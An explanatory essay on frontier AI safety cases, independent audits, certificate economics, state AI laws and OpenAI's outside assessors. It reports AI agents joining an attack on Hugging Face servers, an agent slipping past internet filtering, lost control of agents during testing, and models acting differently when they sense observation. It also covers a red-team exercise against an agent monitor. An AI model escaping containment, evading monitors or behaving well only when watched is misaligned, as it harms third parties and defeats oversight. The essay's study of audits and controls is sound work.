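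According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Those in charge of the run should be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into another model's training data.

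Giving each reviewer a veto is a good defence against the complacency of the Nimrod case, provided that at least one reviewer doesn't share the training team's assumptions. However, the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. Much of it also consists of good practices, such as keeping unalterable records, which help investigators after an incident, but a safety case would have to explain how much they reduce the risk of one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the measures would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

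OpenAI had put some of this into effect by November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models that have tools.

OpenAI's leaders then suggested a version for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten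 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore pass the intended level of capability without triggering the requirement. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce it.

### Claims that still lack evidence

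The weakest claim in a frontier safety case is that the model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. Models can often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test hardly helps to establish whether this claim is true or false. That makes it weak evidence by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it does not rest its case on this claim and depends more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring.

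Claims about monitoring have better support, but the evidence comes from earlier models and from partly trained versions of the current one. This is because a safety case for a training run has to be ready before the run produces its most capable version. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a developer that measured how often its monitors caught the older model and assumed the same rate for the newer one would have been too confident.

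No AI developer can yet support a claim about very rare catastrophes with numbers like those used in aviation. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which is commonly taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers infer that a system meets this standard from the failure rates of its parts and an understanding of how those parts work together, because testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Developers of frontier models have no comparable understanding of their systems, and nobody has settled what rate of catastrophe would be acceptable.

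Containment is the most promising place for strong evidence, because a sandbox is ordinary software and engineers can sometimes prove how such software will behave. But the proof has to cover the right property. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past the company's internet restrictions through a gap in the filtering and queried a public chatbot. Proving that the filter matched its specification would have prevented this only if the specification had covered that route.

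## Auditors, certificates and public reports

Most people who depend on an AI developer's precautions cannot inspect them. Hugging Face could not inspect the sandbox that was supposed to keep OpenAI's agents away from its servers in July 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the filter that its agent got past in September. Outsiders can read what a developer publishes, but the developer decides what to publish, and it gains customers and investors if readers believe it.

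In 1970 the economist George Akerlof argued that when buyers can't tell a sound used car from a bad one (a "lemon"), they offer an average price for both, so owners of sound cars have less reason to sell. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A developer that pays for safety teams and careful testing can't charge more for its product if a careless rival describes its own in the same words.

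Publishing more is only a partial remedy. A company that documents its model's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, so companies have a reason to say little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some details should stay confidential, and others need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can examine such evidence in private and publish a conclusion. Developers accept this in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company uses outside testers to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots.

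### From criteria to consequences

An audit has six steps, and a failure at any of them can spoil the rest. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the table shows the six steps in their investigation. They had no agreed standard to apply because they were investigating an incident, not doing a routine audit.

| Step | What it requires | The Hugging Face investigation |
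|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A standard to judge against | No agreed standard, though METR had published questions for such inquiries in July |
| Access | Records, systems and people | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Examination | The auditor's own tests and analysis | So much material that the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents |
| Finding | A conclusion, with its uncertainty | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack |
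| Publication | Freedom to report bad news | A public report in August |
| Consequence | Someone who has to act on the finding | None that METR could impose |

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first allowed only two days for the assessment. The assessment team acknowledged that its AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones concludes that the study was incomplete. That is fair, but the study also gave the public an account of the attack that did not come only from the company responsible, so even a short visit can be useful.

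### What a certificate is worth

Many audits end in a certificate, which reduces the finding to a pass. Its value to a buyer depends heavily on how often the audit passes systems that should have failed. If b is the share of systems that deserve trust, s the share of those that pass, and f the share of the others that pass, then

P(deserves trust | certified) = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Take 1,000 systems, of which 300 deserve trust.

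| | Lenient audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving systems that pass | 95% of 300 = 285 | 95% of 300 = 285 |
| Other systems that pass | 40% of 700 = 280 | 5% of 700 = 35 |
| All certified systems | 565 | 320 |
| Share of certified systems that deserve trust | 50% | 89% |

A buyer who relies on the lenient certificate is right about half the time, against 30 per cent for one who picks at random. The strict audit does better only because it passes fewer bad systems. Even if it wrongly failed 35 per cent of good systems, 85 per cent of its certificates would still be correct. Buyers therefore need an auditor that rarely passes a bad system, while a developer choosing an auditor has more reason to prefer one that rarely fails its clients.

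How often a certificate is right also depends on who applies. If all the undeserving developers applied but only half the deserving ones did, the lenient audit would certify 280 bad systems and about 143 good ones. Its certificate would be right 34 per cent of the time, hardly better than having no certificate. The strict audit's certificate would still be right 80 per cent of the time.

Refusals can be more informative than passes. Of the 435 systems that the lenient audit rejects when everyone applies, only 15 deserve trust. A public list of failures would therefore help buyers a great deal, but a certifier that depends on fees has little reason to publish one because it would deter applicants.

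### Website seals and hiring audits

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that 5.4 per cent of websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, and dubious sites had more reason to apply because they had more to gain from looking respectable.

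A shopper who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been worse off than one who ignored it, although SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure exactly what the seal promised, and nearly 95 per cent of the sites with a seal passed them. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission, which said TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times.

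Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify applicants. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that ignores the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The selection rates in nearly all the posted audits met the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to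 them.

Enforcement was also weak. The city relied mainly on complaints, and by mid-2025 it had received two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Even an employer that complies fully can publish a poor result from the compulsory audit and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias.

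### Who pays the auditor and who can sue

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. The campaign group Transparency Coalition points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that big accounting firms stake their reputations on their clients' accounts, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of the energy company Enron.

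The Andersen case also shows what can go wrong when companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine them or bar them from practice. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue an auditor who approved false accounts.

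Even with these safeguards, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the 2023 audits they examined. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, which may still have been right. But accountants have had a century of practice and agreed standards, so the figure is a reason not to assume that copying them will be enough to give AI reliable auditors.

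The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. At these plants, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent and pollution fell too.

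The researchers made these changes together, so nobody knows how much the payment contributed. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a claim that a model won't deceive its developer. Still, the result is a good reason not to let the company choose its auditor.

AI evaluators are funded in different ways. METR says on its page *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to models and credits (tokens) for using them. It relies on donors, and CNBC (2026) reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a company can still refuse an unpaid evaluator access after an unfavourable report. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands. An AI evaluator that makes a serious mistake risks its reputation, but no equivalent of the PCAOB yet inspects its work.

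### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits of frontier developers with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that, from January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The audits are annual, according to the Transparency Coalition. Developers must also publish their own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

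California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. The state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has commissioned a study on licensing. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers. The non-profit Fathom promotes this model, in which the government licenses the verifiers. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors who depend on AI companies for income might start "rubber-stamping stuff".

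At the federal level, companies have so far only made promises. The one-page accord that President Trump presented to technology executives at the White House on 29 September encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Measured against the six steps, it leaves companies to decide the criteria, the access and the consequences.

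### The promise of employee-like access

Anthropic and OpenAI had made more specific promises earlier that month. In a 12 September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access".

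Anthropic then announced it would bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work itself. It acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own funds.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability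 to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The researchers wrote to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outsiders and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with these recommendations and said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

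The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details. But in either case, the dismissals could weaken future audits, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an auditor are safe and may avoid talking to auditors at all.

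### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
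| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

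Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

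Many safety researchers said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

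OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that auditors who can speak only to approved staff and must leave after six weeks do not have the normal employee access that was promised. But the agreements are still more useful than the dispute suggests. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. OpenAI needs these claims for its safety cases, so an outsider who found one of them false would serve the public even without seeing the company's messages. Zvi identifies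 a more serious omission, that none of the auditors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced the agreements. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

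According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing were a public nuisance, which in law means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

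Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. In these cases, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing; they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour. No court had ruled on the claims when the case was filed.

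Bonta has powers that no auditor has. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, whereas METR had to wait for an invitation. If the court accepts the claim about misleading statements, AI companies will have to be more careful about what they tell the public. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and can take years, so audits are still needed alongside it.

### Grading audits, certifying results and checking disclosures

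Miles Brundage and colleagues propose grading the audits themselves, using four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The group recommends Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI in general. Level 2 requires more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more closely at the whole organisation, because even an unreleased model can do harm inside a company. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon.

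Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. The grades would make it harder for a company to present a brief, restricted visit as a full inspection. But AI developers could settle for level 1, as most manufacturers settled for a low grade under the Orange Book. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by asking governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

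Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI systems to be certified on their results. They compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, and found none that required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only one, Switzerland's Digital Trust Label, scored well as a signal to buyers. Under their proposal, independent certifiers would assess systems in use, measure benefits as well as risks, and award certificates in several tiers that buyers can compare. They cite SOC 2 as a precedent. It is a voluntary audit of how companies handle customers' data, and it became almost compulsory once large customers began to demand it.

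They expect the objection that companies lack the evidence for such certificates, and reply that leading developers already have the test results, monitoring logs and incident records needed for the lowest tier. This makes the scheme easier to start but also makes the lowest tier the weakest part of the proposal. If certifiers mostly collected documents that careful and careless companies can both produce, the basic certificate would resemble the lenient audit in the table. The higher tiers are more promising because they demand stronger evidence of results. The best source of such evidence is a controlled trial like the one in Swedish breast screening, but few AI products have been through one.

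One legal objection to voluntary certificates is that regulation has more authority. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that certification can operate while legislators catch up. Voluntary schemes start sooner than regulation, but a developer with something to hide can decline to join.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, discusses how to put SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, into practice. The law lets developers design their own safety measures but makes them disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. The report defends this approach as a way to learn about risks before setting detailed rules that might soon be out of date. It also argues that California needs stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents to verify developers' claims well.

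### Independence, access and methods

Some experts think embedding auditors in companies makes them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they are meant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Rotating auditors and making them wait before they take jobs at the companies would reduce the danger while preserving that access. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for auditors who want to join the companies and for company staff who want to become auditors.

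Critics and AI companies make similar proposals for funding evaluators. Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* recommends that AI companies finance a separate non-profit to pay the evaluators, and that they disclose the terms of every review. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants the law to require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Anthropic's proposal is close to what worked in Gujarat. The company does not yet meet this standard itself, because the proposal would rule out its arrangement with Accenture.

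Arrangements for auditor access have to protect the auditor's secrets as well as the company's, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them. In a pilot with AVERI, Google DeepMind used a set-up that, according to its staff, prevented the company from seeing the evaluator's prompts. This protects the test questions, but it does not help an auditor who needs to interview employees or inspect a training run.

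Models can also complicate audits by responding differently to different users. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when the model does not think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen, and admits that the field does not know how to solve this.

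Outside evaluators have produced useful findings even with these methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more access and editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. The report came out in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The attack was a different kind of failure, but the report had already given readers a reason to watch internal agents more closely.

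In October METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses. Auditors can find weaknesses like these without a perfect method or complete access.

An annual audit like the one Illinois will require may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would add reviews after major releases or incidents, with automated monitoring in between. A company that releases a new model every two months could need at least six reviews a year, and there are not yet enough qualified auditors.
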